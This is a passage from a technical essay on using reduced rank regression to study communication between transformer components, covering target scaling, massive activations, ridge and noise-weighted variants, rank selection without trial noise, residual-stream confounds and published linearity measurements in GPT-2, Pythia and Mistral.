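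With variances 1 and 9, the actual total is $4 \times 1 + 1 \times 9 = 13$. Pairing the larger gain with the larger variance would give $4 \times 9 + 1 \times 1 = 37$. The index is 0 because the actual total is the lower of the two. It is also 0 with variances 1 and 3. A companion index for the target measures whether communicated variance falls along the target's largest fluctuations. When a linear map predicts the target perfectly, as here, that index is 0/0, which is undefined. This is unlikely with neural recordings, but it could happen between two points in a transformer with only a linear map between them.

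### The units of the target affect the answer

Multiplying a source unit by ten does not change the fitted values, because its weights shrink by the same factor. Rescaling a target unit, however, does change the fit. In the first version of the example, with communicated variances of 4 and 9, suppose someone records $y_1$ in units half as large. Its values double, its communicated variance rises from 4 to 16, and reduced rank regression switches from $x_2$ to $x_1$, even though the relationship between source and target has not changed.

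Izenman makes this choice explicit in the 1979 report by minimizing a weighted error, $(y - \hat y)^\top \Gamma (y - \hat y)$, averaged over the data. The matrix $\Gamma$ sets how heavily errors in each target direction count. Ordinary reduced rank regression uses the identity matrix. Setting $\Gamma$ to the inverse of the target's covariance gives canonical correlation analysis, which is unaffected by linear changes of units. Using the source as its own target, with $\Gamma$ as the identity, gives principal component analysis.

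In the recordings from V1 and V2, every target unit was a spike count, so the targets shared a common scale. Inside a transformer component, the scale of each coordinate can be arbitrary. Multiplying a row of an attention head's value matrix $W_V$ by ten and dividing the matching column of its output matrix $W_O$ by ten leaves the product $W_O W_V$ unchanged, so the head writes the same vectors to the residual stream. But if the target is the head's 64 internal value coordinates, the variance of the rescaled coordinate rises a hundredfold, and that coordinate may determine the first predictive direction. Using the vectors the head writes as the target avoids this problem.

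A few coordinates of the residual stream can also have extremely large values without anyone rescaling them. These massive activations are common in large language models. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces them to a particular MLP layer and a single channel of its input. When that channel's value is large enough, or small enough in some models, the layer's output approaches a mixture of a few columns of its output matrix. Those columns have very large entries in a few positions, so the layer writes very large values to those coordinates of the stream.

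The size of the effect varies greatly between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but a maximum of only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B. In models with large values in their middle layers, one or two principal components accounted for 50 to 90 percent of the variance there, while models without such values needed hundreds of components.

Suppose a target has 1,536 dimensions. One of them equals 8,000 at one token position in every thousand and zero elsewhere, so its variance is about 64,000. Each of the others has variance 1, for a total of 1,535. A source that predicts one fortieth of the large dimension's variance explains 1,600 units of variance, more than it could by predicting all the other dimensions perfectly. The first predictive direction will therefore be used almost entirely to predict the large dimension.

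Such a direction may contain very little information about the text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that once a massive activation appears, the stream vector at that position points in nearly the same direction for different inputs and remains stable over the following layers. A regression dominated by this direction would mostly distinguish positions that have a massive activation from those that don't. Subtracting the mean does not help, because the large values occur at only some positions.

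The problem is most serious when the target is the residual stream or the output of the layer that creates the large values. Researchers can leave the affected positions out of the fit, or they can record the normalized stream that components read, in which the vectors at all positions have about the same length before the learned scale is applied. Standardizing each dimension separately would also remove the imbalance, but it would give dimensions that barely vary as much weight as those that vary a lot.

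### Ridge penalties and correlated noise

When samples are few or source units are strongly correlated, small errors in the data can produce large errors in the least-squares weights. Ridge regression counters this by adding a penalty on large weights, $\lambda \|W\|_F^2$, to the squared error. Mukherjee and Zhu combined it with the rank limit through a simple device. They add one artificial observation per source unit, in which that unit equals $\sqrt\lambda$ and every other source and target unit equals zero. Ordinary reduced rank regression on the enlarged data set then solves the penalized problem:

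$$\hat W_\lambda = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top Y, \qquad \hat W_{\lambda,r} = \hat W_\lambda V_r V_r^\top ,$$

where $V_r$ now holds the top $r$ eigenvectors of $Y^\top X \hat W_\lambda$. Wu and Pillow derive this version in an appendix, but their main text takes the principal components of the ridge predictions $X\hat W_\lambda$. The two calculations can give different directions when $\lambda$ is above zero, because the second leaves the penalty out when it chooses the target directions.

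Wu and Pillow tested the ridge version on one session with 111 V1 neurons and 37 V2 neurons. It predicted held-out V2 activity better than the standard method at every rank from 1 to 10, and the advantage grew with rank. The best rank in this session rose from 4 to 7, since the three extra dimensions improved prediction only once the penalty had reduced overfitting.

Researchers can usually collect as many activations from a transformer as they need, so scarce data is a weaker reason for a ridge penalty. But a source may lack variance in some directions however much data they collect. An attention head in GPT-2 small writes 768 numbers that always lie in a 64-dimensional subspace, so the covariance matrix of its output has no inverse and the ordinary formula fails. A small ridge penalty fixes this, but it is cleaner to use the head's 64 coordinates before $W_O$ as the source, if they all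 vary independently.

A drawback of the penalty is that it makes the result depend on the scale of the source, because it shrinks the weights most along directions where the source varies least. A low-variance direction that strongly affects the target already has little communicated variance, and the penalty reduces that variance further.

A second extension deals with noise in the target. Ordinary reduced rank regression treats errors in all target units alike, which is the best choice when the noise is independent and equally large in every unit. If the noise has covariance $\Omega$, the maximum likelihood solution for normal noise gives less weight to the noisier target directions. In Izenman's notation, this means setting $\Gamma = \Omega^{-1}$. One rescales the target to make its noise uniform, applies the three steps, and then reverses the rescaling:

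$$\hat W_{\Omega,r} = \hat W\,\Omega^{-1/2}\,\tilde V_r \tilde V_r^\top\,\Omega^{1/2},$$

where $\tilde V_r$ contains the top $r$ eigenvectors of $\Omega^{-1/2}\hat W^\top X^\top X \hat W\,\Omega^{-1/2}$. The noise covariance is rarely known in advance. Wu and Pillow start with the identity matrix, fit the weights, estimate $\Omega$ from the residuals, and repeat until the estimates settle, which typically took between one and ten rounds.

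On the same V1–V2 session, this method predicted better than the standard one at every rank above 3. The gain was smaller than with the ridge penalty, perhaps because limited data made the estimate of $\Omega$ inaccurate.

A transformer has no comparable noise when it runs deterministically. The residuals then consist of whatever a linear function of the source does not predict, including nonlinear effects and input from other components. Weighting by their inverse covariance would give the least weight to the target directions that these influences affect most. This might help isolate the source's contribution, but the usual statistical justification no longer applies. If the linear fit is exact, as in the two-unit example, $\Omega$ is zero and has no inverse.

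### From language-model activations to brain recordings

In *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (October 2026), Paris and Finn used reduced rank regression to predict human brain activity, with transformer activations as the source. The brain activity came from people listening to natural speech, and the activations came from language models processing the transcript. The brain data included recordings from electrodes inside the skull during a podcast and a film, and functional MRI scans of people listening to stories. The activations were taken from five depths in each of five trained models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B, with a randomly initialized GPT-2 as a control.

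Paris and Finn fitted a ridge regression from the activations to all the brain signals and used the leading components of its predictions to get a set of source directions at each rank. They projected the activations onto those directions, fitted a new ridge regression, and measured the correlation between its predictions and held-out brain activity. For comparison, they did the same with the principal components of the activations.

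Reduced rank regression needed only 1 to 3 percent of the original dimensions to reach 99 percent of peak performance for both weakly and strongly predicted brain signals. For the podcast recordings, it needed 20 dimensions on average, while principal components generally needed hundreds. The low-rank models also often predicted better than a ridge regression on the full activations, which principal components did not achieve. The directions that best predict brain activity are therefore quite different from those along which the activations vary most.

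The subspaces generalized well to people whose recordings Paris and Finn had left out of the fit. They generalized less well between data sets, which differed in their texts, participants and recording methods. The loss in transfer tended to be larger where the principal components of the activations also transferred poorly ($r = 0.58$), so some of it probably came from the change of text. The kind of recording seemed to matter too. The subspaces for the two electrode data sets emphasized similar linguistic features (correlation 0.70), but neither resembled the subspace for the MRI data in this respect.

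The target in this study is a brain rather than another component of the transformer. The language model did not influence the listeners, so the directions that predict the brain's responses cannot be directions through which the model drives them. The model's activations and the brain's responses are related because both depend on the same words. This relationship can be indirect. For example, the loudness of the speech was easier to decode from the reduced rank subspace than from the same number of principal components, although the models had received only text. Paris and Finn suggest that the subspace preserves linguistic features that happen to vary with loudness and help predict how a brain responds to sound.

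They do not establish why so few dimensions were enough. The recordings may be too coarse to contain more, or the language models may lack some of the information in the brain signals. The first explanation would not apply to a transformer component, because researchers can record all of its activations.

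## How many dimensions a channel has, with and without noise

Reduced rank regression gives the best linear map at every rank, but researchers still have to choose the rank. In brain recordings, noise limits how many dimensions they can detect. A transformer that processes a fixed text has no such noise, which changes what a selected rank means. The lack of noise also affects two of the assumptions needed to treat predictive directions as driving directions: that the noise is unrelated to the source, and that the source varies in every direction.

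### Choosing a rank from held-out data

Raising the rank never increases the error on the data used for the fit, so researchers judge each rank on other data. In cross-validation, they divide the samples into, say, ten parts, fit the map on nine, and measure how well it predicts the tenth. They repeat this until each part has been the test set once. Accuracy on the test sets usually rises with rank, levels off, and then slowly falls as the extra dimensions fit chance patterns in the training data.

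The curve is often nearly flat around its maximum, so the best rank can change considerably from one random split to another. Semedo's rule, which takes the smallest rank within one standard error of the best, is more stable. Wu and Pillow note that it also drops dimensions that account for little variance. But its answer depends on the size of the experiment, because the standard error shrinks as data accumulate. A dimension that the rule drops in a small experiment may count in a larger one on the same neurons.

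Overfitting depends on the number of free parameters. An $m \times n$ matrix of rank $r$ has $r(m+n-r)$ free parameters. Its factors $U$ and $V$ together have $r(m+n)$ entries, but $r^2$ of these only fix the choice of axes. With 768 source and 768 target units, a rank-10 map has 15,260 free parameters, compared with 589,824 for an unrestricted map.

Suppose every target unit has independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and there are $T$ samples. In ordinary least squares, each free weight adds $\sigma^2/T$ to the average squared error of the fitted values. With 100,000 samples, the unrestricted fit adds about $5.9\sigma^2$ summed over the 768 target units, while the rank-10 fit adds roughly $0.15\sigma^2$. The restriction reduces the total error if the omitted dimensions account for less target variance than the difference between these two amounts.

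### A threshold set by the noise

Bunea, She and Wegkamp (2010), in *Optimal selection of reduced rank estimators of high-dimensional matrices*, turned this trade-off into a rule. They choose the matrix that minimizes

$$\|Y - XW\|_F^2 + \mu\,\mathrm{rank}(W),$$

where $\mu$ is a fixed price per dimension. Adding dimension $j$ reduces the squared error by $Tc_j$, where $c_j$ is its communicated variance. The solution therefore keeps the dimensions for which $Tc_j \ge \mu$. Equivalently, it keeps the singular values of the fitted values that are at least $\sqrt\mu$.

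The price should be just high enough to exclude dimensions that noise alone could produce. Even if the source had no relation to the target, least squares would fit some of the noise, and the fitted values would have nonzero singular values. Bunea and colleagues show that for independent normal noise the largest of these is on average at most $\sigma(\sqrt n + \sqrt q)$. Here $n$ is the number of target units and $q$ is the number of dimensions in which the source varies. A dimension should therefore count only if

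$$c_j > \frac{\sigma^2(\sqrt n + \sqrt q)^2}{T}.$$

The effective rank is the number of true dimensions whose singular values are above the threshold. If a map has rank 100 but only three large singular values, with the other 97 close to zero, an analyst can hope to recover three dimensions. The rule gives the effective rank with high probability if no true singular value is too close to the threshold.

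Their bound on the prediction error, divided by the number of samples to match the notation here, is

$$\frac1T\,\mathbb{E}\,\|X\hat W - XW\|_F^2 \;\lesssim\; \min_k\Big[\sum_{j>k} c_j + \frac{\sigma^2 k\,(\sqrt n+\sqrt q)^2}{T}\Big],$$

where the $c_j$ are the true communicated variances and $\lesssim$ means "at most a constant times". The sum is the target variance lost by omitting dimensions, and the other term is the cost of estimating the $k$ dimensions kept. Their method comes close to the best possible compromise without knowing the true map.

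It does need a value for $\sigma^2$, which they estimate from the least-squares residuals. This works badly when there are barely more samples than source dimensions, because the regression then leaves almost no residuals. Bing and Wegkamp (2017), in *Adaptive estimation of the rank of the coefficient matrix*, avoid the separate noise estimate by minimizing

$$\frac{\|Y - \hat Y_k\|_F^2}{Tn - \lambda k}$$

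over the rank $k$, where $\hat Y_k$ is the fit at that rank. They begin with a large $\lambda$, which gives a rank that is very unlikely to be too high. They then use that rank to justify a smaller $\lambda$, and repeat until the rank stops rising.

The theoretical paper *Near-optimal Rank Adaptive Inference of High Dimensional Matrices* (2025) finds that the best effective rank depends on the matrix, the source data and the sample size. It also finds that least squares followed by a threshold is nearly optimal.

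### More trials reveal more dimensions

The threshold falls as the number of samples $T$ grows, so weaker dimensions become detectable. For 100 source neurons and 22 target neurons, the threshold is about $0.22\sigma^2$ with 1,000 samples and $0.05\sigma^2$ with 4,000.

Semedo used cross-validation rather than this threshold, but the number of dimensions found in the V1–V2 recordings also depended on the amount of data. With 100 trials, or 1,000 samples, the regression found an average of one predictive dimension for both V2 and held-out V1. With all 400 trials, it found 2.2 for V2 and 3.5 for held-out V1. The accuracy of the full regression changed only modestly over this range, but a study with 100 trials would have missed the main result, the gap in dimensions between V2 and held-out V1. Semedo expected this gap to widen with more trials.

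Unrecorded neurons have a similar effect to noise. Semedo simulated correlated source populations of 500 to 10,000 neurons and made each of 30 target neurons an exact weighted sum of the source neurons. The simulation had no noise, so a regression on the whole source population predicted the target perfectly. A regression on only 100 of the source neurons did much worse.

| Source neurons in total | Source neurons observed | Share of target variance predicted |
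|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.19 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.10 |

The average in the real recordings was 0.14. One percent of the neurons could predict ten percent of the variance because the neurons were correlated. Neurons outside the sample fully determined the rest of the target's activity, but in the regression it was indistinguishable from random variation.

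When some neurons are unobserved, the regression can find fewer dimensions as well as predict less accurately. In Semedo's related simulation of a physical bottleneck, the true map had rank 30, but the regression found only about 15 dimensions. Semedo attributes the shortfall to the small number of observed source neurons and the finite number of samples.

### A network has no trial-to-trial noise

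In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) proposes that neuroscientists check their methods on artificial neural networks, where they can observe and alter every unit. If a method misleads them there, the cause can't be an unrecorded brain region. Lindsay adds that the network must not violate the method's assumptions.

The solution to reduced rank regression does not rely on any assumption about noise, but the theory for choosing the rank can rely on one. For example, Bunea and colleagues assume that the errors are random and independent across samples.

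When a trained transformer processes the same text twice, its activations are identical, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware. Sampling the next token at random only changes which text the model processes. Semedo's preprocessing would therefore leave nothing to analyze. If a researcher ran one prompt 400 times and subtracted the average activation at each position, every entry of $X$ and $Y$ would be zero.

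A regression across different texts still has errors, but they have other causes. If $x$ and $y$ are the source and target activations at a randomly chosen token, with their means removed, the expected squared error splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\|y - W^\top x\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|y - \mathbb{E}[y\mid x]\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|\mathbb{E}[y\mid x] - W^\top x\|^2 .$$

The first part is the variation in the target among texts that produce the same source activation, which comes from inputs that the regression leaves out. The second part is the nonlinear remainder, the difference between the average target activation for a given $x$ and the linear prediction. Both depend only on the text, so averaging over repeated runs doesn't reduce them.

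The two parts can be hard to tell apart. A source with hundreds of dimensions may have a different activation for every text in a corpus, in which case $x$ would identify the text and therefore determine $y$. The first part would then be zero and the whole error would count as nonlinear, even if the source had no effect on the target. A researcher therefore cannot infer from the size of the error how much the target depends on other components.

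This also makes it harder to justify assuming that the noise is unrelated to the source. A transformer has nothing like the random spiking that gave this assumption some support in V2. Everything else that affects the target comes from the same text as the source activation, and will often covary with it. The assumption is therefore only as plausible as the separate assumption that the two components share no other inputs. Researchers can record every component, but this helps only if they include the relevant ones in the analysis.

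The theory of Bunea and colleagues allows the target's expected value to be a nonlinear function of the source, in which case their method estimates its best linear approximation. In a network without noise, the target equals its expected value, so $\sigma = 0$ and the threshold is also zero. Every dimension with any communicated variance then counts. An analyst who estimates $\sigma^2$ from the residuals gets a positive threshold, but only because the formula treats nonlinear effects and omitted inputs as noise.

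### Why the selected rank rises with the number of tokens

The choice of texts also adds randomness. In each sample of tokens, the part of the target that the linear map can't predict correlates with the source by chance, so a different sample gives somewhat different weights. These chance correlations shrink as the sample grows, much as they do with noise.

For a rough calculation, suppose the unpredicted part of the target is independent noise with variance 1 in each unit. The source and target each have 768 dimensions, and the true communicated variances are $c_j = 100/j^2$, starting with 100, 25, 11.1 and 6.25. All 768 of these variances add up to 164, or about 18 percent of the target's total variance. With $n = q = 768$, the threshold is $3{,}072/T$.

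| Tokens | Threshold for $c_j$ | Dimensions above it | Share of communicated variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.31 | 18 | 96.8% |
| 100,000 | 0.031 | 57 | 99.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0031 | 180 | 99.7% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.00031 | 570 | 99.97% |

The relationship between the two components is the same in every row, but each tenfold increase in tokens roughly triples the number of dimensions. The added dimensions account for almost no variance. When the number of units is fixed and the sample grows, Bunea and colleagues need a somewhat higher threshold, with $q$ replaced by $q\ln T$. The counts are then lower but still rise with the number of tokens.

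The count stops growing only when it reaches the true rank of the best linear map. For some targets that rank has a known limit, such as 64 for what an attention head in GPT-2 small writes to the residual stream. A large MLP layer may impose no useful limit.

Calling a channel low-dimensional therefore requires a criterion that does not depend on the number of tokens. One option is to report how many dimensions account for a fixed share of the communicated variance. In this example, 12 dimensions account for 95 percent and 56 account for 99 percent.

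Wu and Pillow suggest another measure, the participation ratio:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j c_j\big)^2}{\sum_j c_j^2}.$$

The participation ratio equals 1 if one dimension has all the communicated variance, and $r$ if $r$ dimensions share it equally. For communicated variances of 6, 3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the sum is 10 and the sum of squares is 45.38, so the ratio is $100/45.38 = 2.2$. Adding 95 dimensions with variance 0.01 each would raise the rank from 5 to 100, but the participation ratio only from 2.2 to 2.6. For the spectrum in the table, the participation ratio is 2.5.

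Estimates of the participation ratio from small samples can be too high, because the fitted values include some noise spread over many dimensions. In the example with 10,000 tokens, this noise adds about 59 to the total of 164 and would raise the estimated ratio to around 4.6. With a million tokens, the estimate would be very close to 2.5. The participation ratio therefore stabilizes as data accumulate, whereas the selected rank keeps rising.

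Neither a share of variance nor a participation ratio shows how important the small dimensions are. Both also depend on the target's units. Adding a massive activation with a communicated variance of 1,600 to the target in the five-dimensional example reduces the participation ratio from 2.2 to 1.01, although the original five dimensions still predict the target as well as before.

### What could take the place of trials

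Without repeated trials, a researcher has to choose which differences between texts should supply the variation, and the choice affects what the regression measures.

The simplest approach is to pool tokens from many unrelated texts. This provides ample data, but it keeps the shared responses to the input that Semedo tried to remove. For example, if two components both respond to French, each will predict the other in a corpus that mixes French and English, even if neither reads from the other.

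Subtracting the average activation for each token would be closer to Semedo's procedure. If the word "bank" occurs 500 times, the researcher averages the source activation over those occurrences, does the same for the target, and analyzes the deviations, which reflect differences in the earlier context. The regression can show whether the source's response to context predicts the target's, but it misses anything the source communicates about the current word.

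Paraphrases have a similar drawback. If the source transmits which city a sentence is about, that information stays the same across paraphrases of the sentence, so subtracting their average removes it and leaves mainly the effects of wording, word order and length. Paraphrases also differ in the number of tokens, so the researcher must decide which positions correspond.

A fixed template keeps the positions aligned. In "The capital of [country] is", the researcher can change the country and record both components at the last token. The activations differ mostly because of the country, and the narrower range of inputs may make a linear approximation more accurate. But 200 countries give at most 200 different source activations, even if each is run repeatedly. With 768 source dimensions, ordinary least squares will usually fit 200 points exactly, even for an unrelated target, so the researcher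 needs held-out countries to tell whether the fit is meaningful.

Another option is to add random noise to the source and observe the target. That creates real trials, but it is an intervention rather than a recording.

Large text samples also contain less independent information than the number of tokens suggests. Tokens from one document share a topic, a language and a style, and attention lets later positions draw on earlier ones. If documents have 1,000 tokens each and the relevant quantity has a correlation of 0.01 between tokens of the same document, the variance of its average is larger by a factor of

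$$1 + 999 \times 0.01 \approx 11 .$$

A million tokens would then be equivalent to only about 91,000 independent ones. For a regression, the effective sample size depends on how strongly the product of source activity and prediction error is correlated within documents, which a researcher would have to measure. Cross-validation should hold out whole documents, because a random split of tokens puts parts of the same document in both the training and test sets. The extra dimensions may then improve the test score only because they fit features of those documents.

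Pooling can also increase the rank, because the channel may differ between contexts. Suppose there are ten equally common contexts and ten source units, each with variance 1. In context $k$, target unit $k$ equals source unit $k$ and all other target units are zero. Within each context, a rank-1 map predicts the target perfectly. Across all contexts, the best linear map has rank 10 and gives each source unit a weight of only 0.1, because its target unit matches it in only a tenth of the data. This map explains 10 percent of the target variance.

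Pooling can hide a dimension too. If the target equals $x$ in half the data and $-x$ in the other half, and $x$ has the same variance in both, the two effects cancel and the pooled regression shows no relationship, although each half has a perfect one.

In V1 and V2, the subspaces for different stimuli overlapped considerably. Semedo used the subspace fitted to one orientation of the stripes to predict responses to another. Even when the two orientations were at right angles, it performed about 75 percent as well as a subspace fitted to the second orientation. This overlap is consistent with the pooled result of 5.2 dimensions for V2, since eight entirely separate subspaces averaging 2.2 dimensions each would have given about 18. Some of the increase from 2.2 to 5.2 may be due to the pooled fit having eight times as much data, rather than to differences between stimuli.

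There is less reason to expect so much overlap in a transformer, because texts differ much more than striped patterns do. Shafran and Geva found that the directions to which a model's outputs are most sensitive change with the context. This suggests that the pooled rank could be far higher than the rank in any one context, although their target was the model's output rather than another component. Comparing the two ranks, with the same number of tokens in each fit, could test this.

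### Directions in which the source does not vary

The assumption that the source varies in every direction is easy to check in a transformer, but it often fails. If the source activity never changes along a direction $v$, then $Xv = 0$. For any vector $a$ with one entry per target unit,

$$X(W + va^\top) = XW + (Xv)a^\top = XW .$$

No amount of this data can therefore show whether the source's effect along $v$ is zero or very large.

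A ridge penalty makes the solution unique without supplying the missing information. Since $X^\top X v = 0$, multiplying $v$ by $X^\top X + \lambda I$ gives $\lambda v$, and therefore

$$v^\top \hat W_\lambda = v^\top (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top Y = \tfrac{1}{\lambda}(Xv)^\top Y = 0 .$$

The estimated effect along $v$ is exactly zero for any positive penalty. Another common solution replaces the missing inverse of $X^\top X$ with a pseudo-inverse, which inverts the matrix only along directions that vary. *On Reduced Rank Regression* (Rudkiewicz and Verbockhaven, 2026) notes that this gives the least-squares solution with the smallest weights before the rank restriction, so the weight along $v$ is again zero. In both cases $v$ looks like a private direction, but researchers should list it separately from directions that vary without helping to predict the target.

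A source might not vary along a direction either because it cannot write in that direction or because the chosen texts never cause it to. A head in GPT-2 small cannot write outside its 64-dimensional subspace on any text, so directions outside that subspace are irrelevant to what the head can do in normal operation. Within the subspace, a corpus without French may leave a French-related direction unused, but an intervention along that direction could still change the target.

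Rare events cause the same problem even in a suitable corpus. If a direction is active at one token in 100,000, and the tokens are independent, a sample of 100,000 tokens has a 37 percent chance of missing it. If the activity has size 10 when it occurs, the direction's variance over the whole corpus is about 0.001, and a gain of 5 would give a communicated variance of 0.025. With the threshold of $3{,}072/T$ from the earlier example, the direction would count only if the sample had more than about 120,000 tokens.

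More data do help when a direction varies a little. For a principal component of the source with variance $s$, the standard error of its estimated effect on one target unit is approximately $\sigma/\sqrt{Ts}$, where $T$ is the number of samples and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. With $s = 0.001$ and $\sigma = 1$, the standard error is 0.5 for 4,000 samples and 0.03 for a million. Researchers who work with transformers can therefore estimate the effects of low-variance directions that could not be estimated precisely from a recording as short as Semedo's.

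A model can predict well and still estimate the weights poorly along these directions. The prediction bound of Bunea and colleagues holds for any source data, but their bound on the error in the weights divides by the smallest eigenvalue of $X^\top X$. If the source barely varies along some direction, that eigenvalue is small and the bound is too large to be of much use. If the source does not vary along that direction at all, the eigenvalue is zero and the bound does not apply.

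In *Adaptive Reduced Rank Regression*, Wu, Wong and colleagues (2019) study data sets with fewer samples than the combined number of source and target dimensions. In such data, the largest estimated principal components of the source are close to the true ones, while the smallest are mostly noise. The number of reliable components grows with the sample size. Because a regression can predict well without estimating all its weights well, they discard the unreliable components before regressing, and prove that under their assumptions this reduces prediction accuracy only slightly. Discarding components could be the wrong choice for finding driving directions, because a discarded direction may have a large effect on the target whenever the source does vary along it.

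Numerical precision also matters when the source has little or no variance in some directions. Rudkiewicz and Verbockhaven compared three mathematically equivalent ways to compute reduced rank regression. In one test, the source and target each had 1,000 dimensions, but the source did not vary in all of them. The fit had rank 900 and used a million samples. On a graphics processor with 32-bit numbers, the three methods had mean squared errors of 0.05, 5.6 and 33. The most accurate method followed the same steps as the standard solution, with a pseudo-inverse. In tests with up to 10,000 samples, 64-bit numbers removed the large differences but took up to 14 times as long. They recommend 64-bit numbers whenever the source may lack variance in some directions. In a transformer, this includes any regression that uses a head's full 768-dimensional write as the source.

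## Shared inputs and the residual stream

Inferring that the source directions that predict the target are the ones that drive it also requires that no other route or shared input links the two. Researchers could not check this in V1 and V2. They know the full wiring of a transformer, and there the assumption fails almost everywhere because any two components read from the same residual stream. The size of the resulting error, and whether recordings of other components can correct it, depend on which activations are chosen as source and target.

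### What to regress on what

Suppose component A reads the stream $x$ and writes $a$, and a later component B writes $b$. A researcher could run at least three regressions.

| Source | Target | What the fitted map approximates |
|---|---|---|
| Stream before a layer | Stream after the layer | The identity plus the layer's update |
| Stream before a component | That component's write | What the component computes from its input |
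| A's write | B's write | A's effect on B, plus everything else that links them |

Only the last of these resembles predicting V2 from V1. In the second case, shared inputs are not a problem for an MLP layer, because the stream at one position is the layer's entire input. If the linear fit is poor, it is only because the layer is nonlinear. An attention layer also receives the stream at earlier positions, which the regression leaves out.

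Regressing B's write on A's also requires a choice of positions. If B is an attention head that always attends to the previous token, A's write at position $i$ has no effect on B's write at position $i$. A same-position regression will probably still find a relationship, because neighbouring tokens share a topic and a language. A better source is the average of A's writes over all positions, weighted by B's attention, with each write first divided by the normalization factor at its position. B's write depends linearly on that average when the attention weights and normalization factors are fixed.

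### Predicting the stream from itself

A layer adds an update $u$ to the stream, so the new stream is $x' = x + u$. The skip connection is the path that carries $x$ forward unchanged. Suppose each coordinate of $x$ has variance 1, and each coordinate of $u$ has variance 0.01 and no linear relationship to $x$. The best linear prediction of $x'$ is then $x$ itself, which leaves an error of 0.01 out of a total variance of 1.01, so $R^2 = 0.99$. This $R^2$ comes entirely from the skip connection, so it doesn't measure anything about the layer.

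More generally, regressing $x'$ on $x$ gives $I + F$, where $F$ is the map from regressing the update alone on $x$. The two regressions have identical errors and differ only in the variance they compare those errors with:

$$1 - R^2_{\text{stream}} = (1 - R^2_{\text{update}})\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}(u)}{\mathrm{tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x')} .$$

If $R^2$ is 0.99 for the stream, then $R^2$ for the update is therefore 0.8 when the update has 5 percent of the new stream's variance, and zero when the update has 1 percent.

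In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) measured linearity between successive layers of GPT, LLaMA, OPT, BLOOM and other models. They centered the target and scaled it to a total squared size of one, so their score, one minus the squared error of the best linear map, equals $R^2$. The score was close to 0.99. When they subtracted each layer's input from its output, it fell significantly. They attribute the high score partly to how little each layer adds to the residual stream.

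A researcher can recover $F$ by subtracting the identity from the fitted map, but only if the fit has no rank limit. If $F = 0$, the stream is in effect its own target, and reduced rank regression returns the stream's principal components.

Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, tested what happens when a model keeps only the highest-variance components of the residual stream. After the fourth block of GPT-2 (a block is an attention layer followed by an MLP layer), two of the 768 dimensions accounted for 90 percent of the stream's variance. Projecting the stream in the middle blocks onto its top eight components kept about 95 percent of the variance but raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 47 to 3,441.

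Subtracting the input is straightforward for a single layer, but the skip connection also links streams many layers apart. Salfati used canonical correlation analysis to find the directions after block 15 of Mistral 7B that best predict the stream after block 31, the last one. The top 128 of these overlapped by 4 percent with the top 128 principal components, which Salfati takes as evidence that high-variance directions are not the important ones. But two random 128-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional stream would overlap by about 3 percent, if overlap means the average squared projection.

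The predictive directions may also not be the important ones. Suppose the stream has variance $s$ along some direction and the intervening blocks add uncorrelated variance $t$. The correlation between the earlier and later streams along that direction is $\sqrt{s/(s+t)}$. A direction with variance 1 to which the blocks add 0.1 has a correlation of 0.95, while one with variance 100 to which they add another 100 has a correlation of only 0.71. The analysis therefore tends to favour directions where the blocks add little variance relative to what is already there.

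A milder version of the problem arises when the source is A's write and the target is the stream that B reads, because $a$ is one of the terms in that stream. The target should be something that B computes, such as its write.

### From the stream to a component's write

Salfati also fitted each block's update without the skip part. In Mistral 7B, $R^2$ rose from 0.17 in the first block to 0.93 in the last. Replacing the last block with a linear map of rank 773 increased perplexity by only 1.71. Replacing five blocks in turn increased it by 151, partly because each replacement changed the activations that later blocks received, which made the later linear fits less accurate.

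*Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT* (2021) measured the linearity of individual components by training a linear approximator for each one and computing the cosine similarity between the real and approximated outputs. This method can make a component look less linear than it is if training stops before the approximator converges. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, found that a linear map trained to approximate one GPT-2 layer had reached an $R^2$ of only about 0.25 after 3,000 steps, while the exact least-squares solution reached 0.95.

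Whipp's study is also the closest published use of reduced rank regression inside a transformer. Whipp regressed what each MLP layer adds to the residual stream on that layer's input in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160m and llama-160m, which all have 12 MLP layers and a 768-dimensional stream. On held-out tokens, $R^2$ ranged from 0.22 to 0.996 across the layers of GPT-2, with large jumps between adjacent layers. The pattern across layers was nearly the same when Whipp replaced the Wikipedia text with a novel or a book of mathematical puzzles.

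Whipp used reduced rank regression to find each layer's effective rank, defined here as the smallest rank that reaches 90 percent of the full map's $R^2$. Whipp also replaced the layer with the full linear map and measured the model's perplexity.

| MLP layer | $R^2$ for the whole write | Median $R^2$ of single coordinates | Effective rank | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, first | 0.79 | 0.63 | 202 | 2.6 |
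| GPT-2, second | 0.95 | 0.26 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Pythia-160m, first | 0.92 | 0.89 | 376 | 52 |
| llama-160m, first | 0.96 | 0.68 | 193 | 76 |

One output coordinate of GPT-2's second layer has about 100 times the median variance, so it dominates both $R^2$ and the effective rank. This makes the layer look like a one-dimensional channel, even though the linear map predicts most of its 768 output coordinates poorly. The earlier problem with target units therefore also occurs in a real layer. The last column shows that predicted variance is also a poor guide to how much using the linear map harms the model. The map for llama-160m's first layer missed only 4 percent of the variance, yet using it did far more damage than using the less accurate map for GPT-2's first layer.

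These results differ from those of Salfati, who reports an $R^2$ of about 0.95 throughout GPT-2. Salfati predicted the update of a whole block, including attention. Salfati's formula for $R^2$ also divides the error by the update's total squared size without first subtracting the update's mean, so a large constant part of the update would count as predicted.

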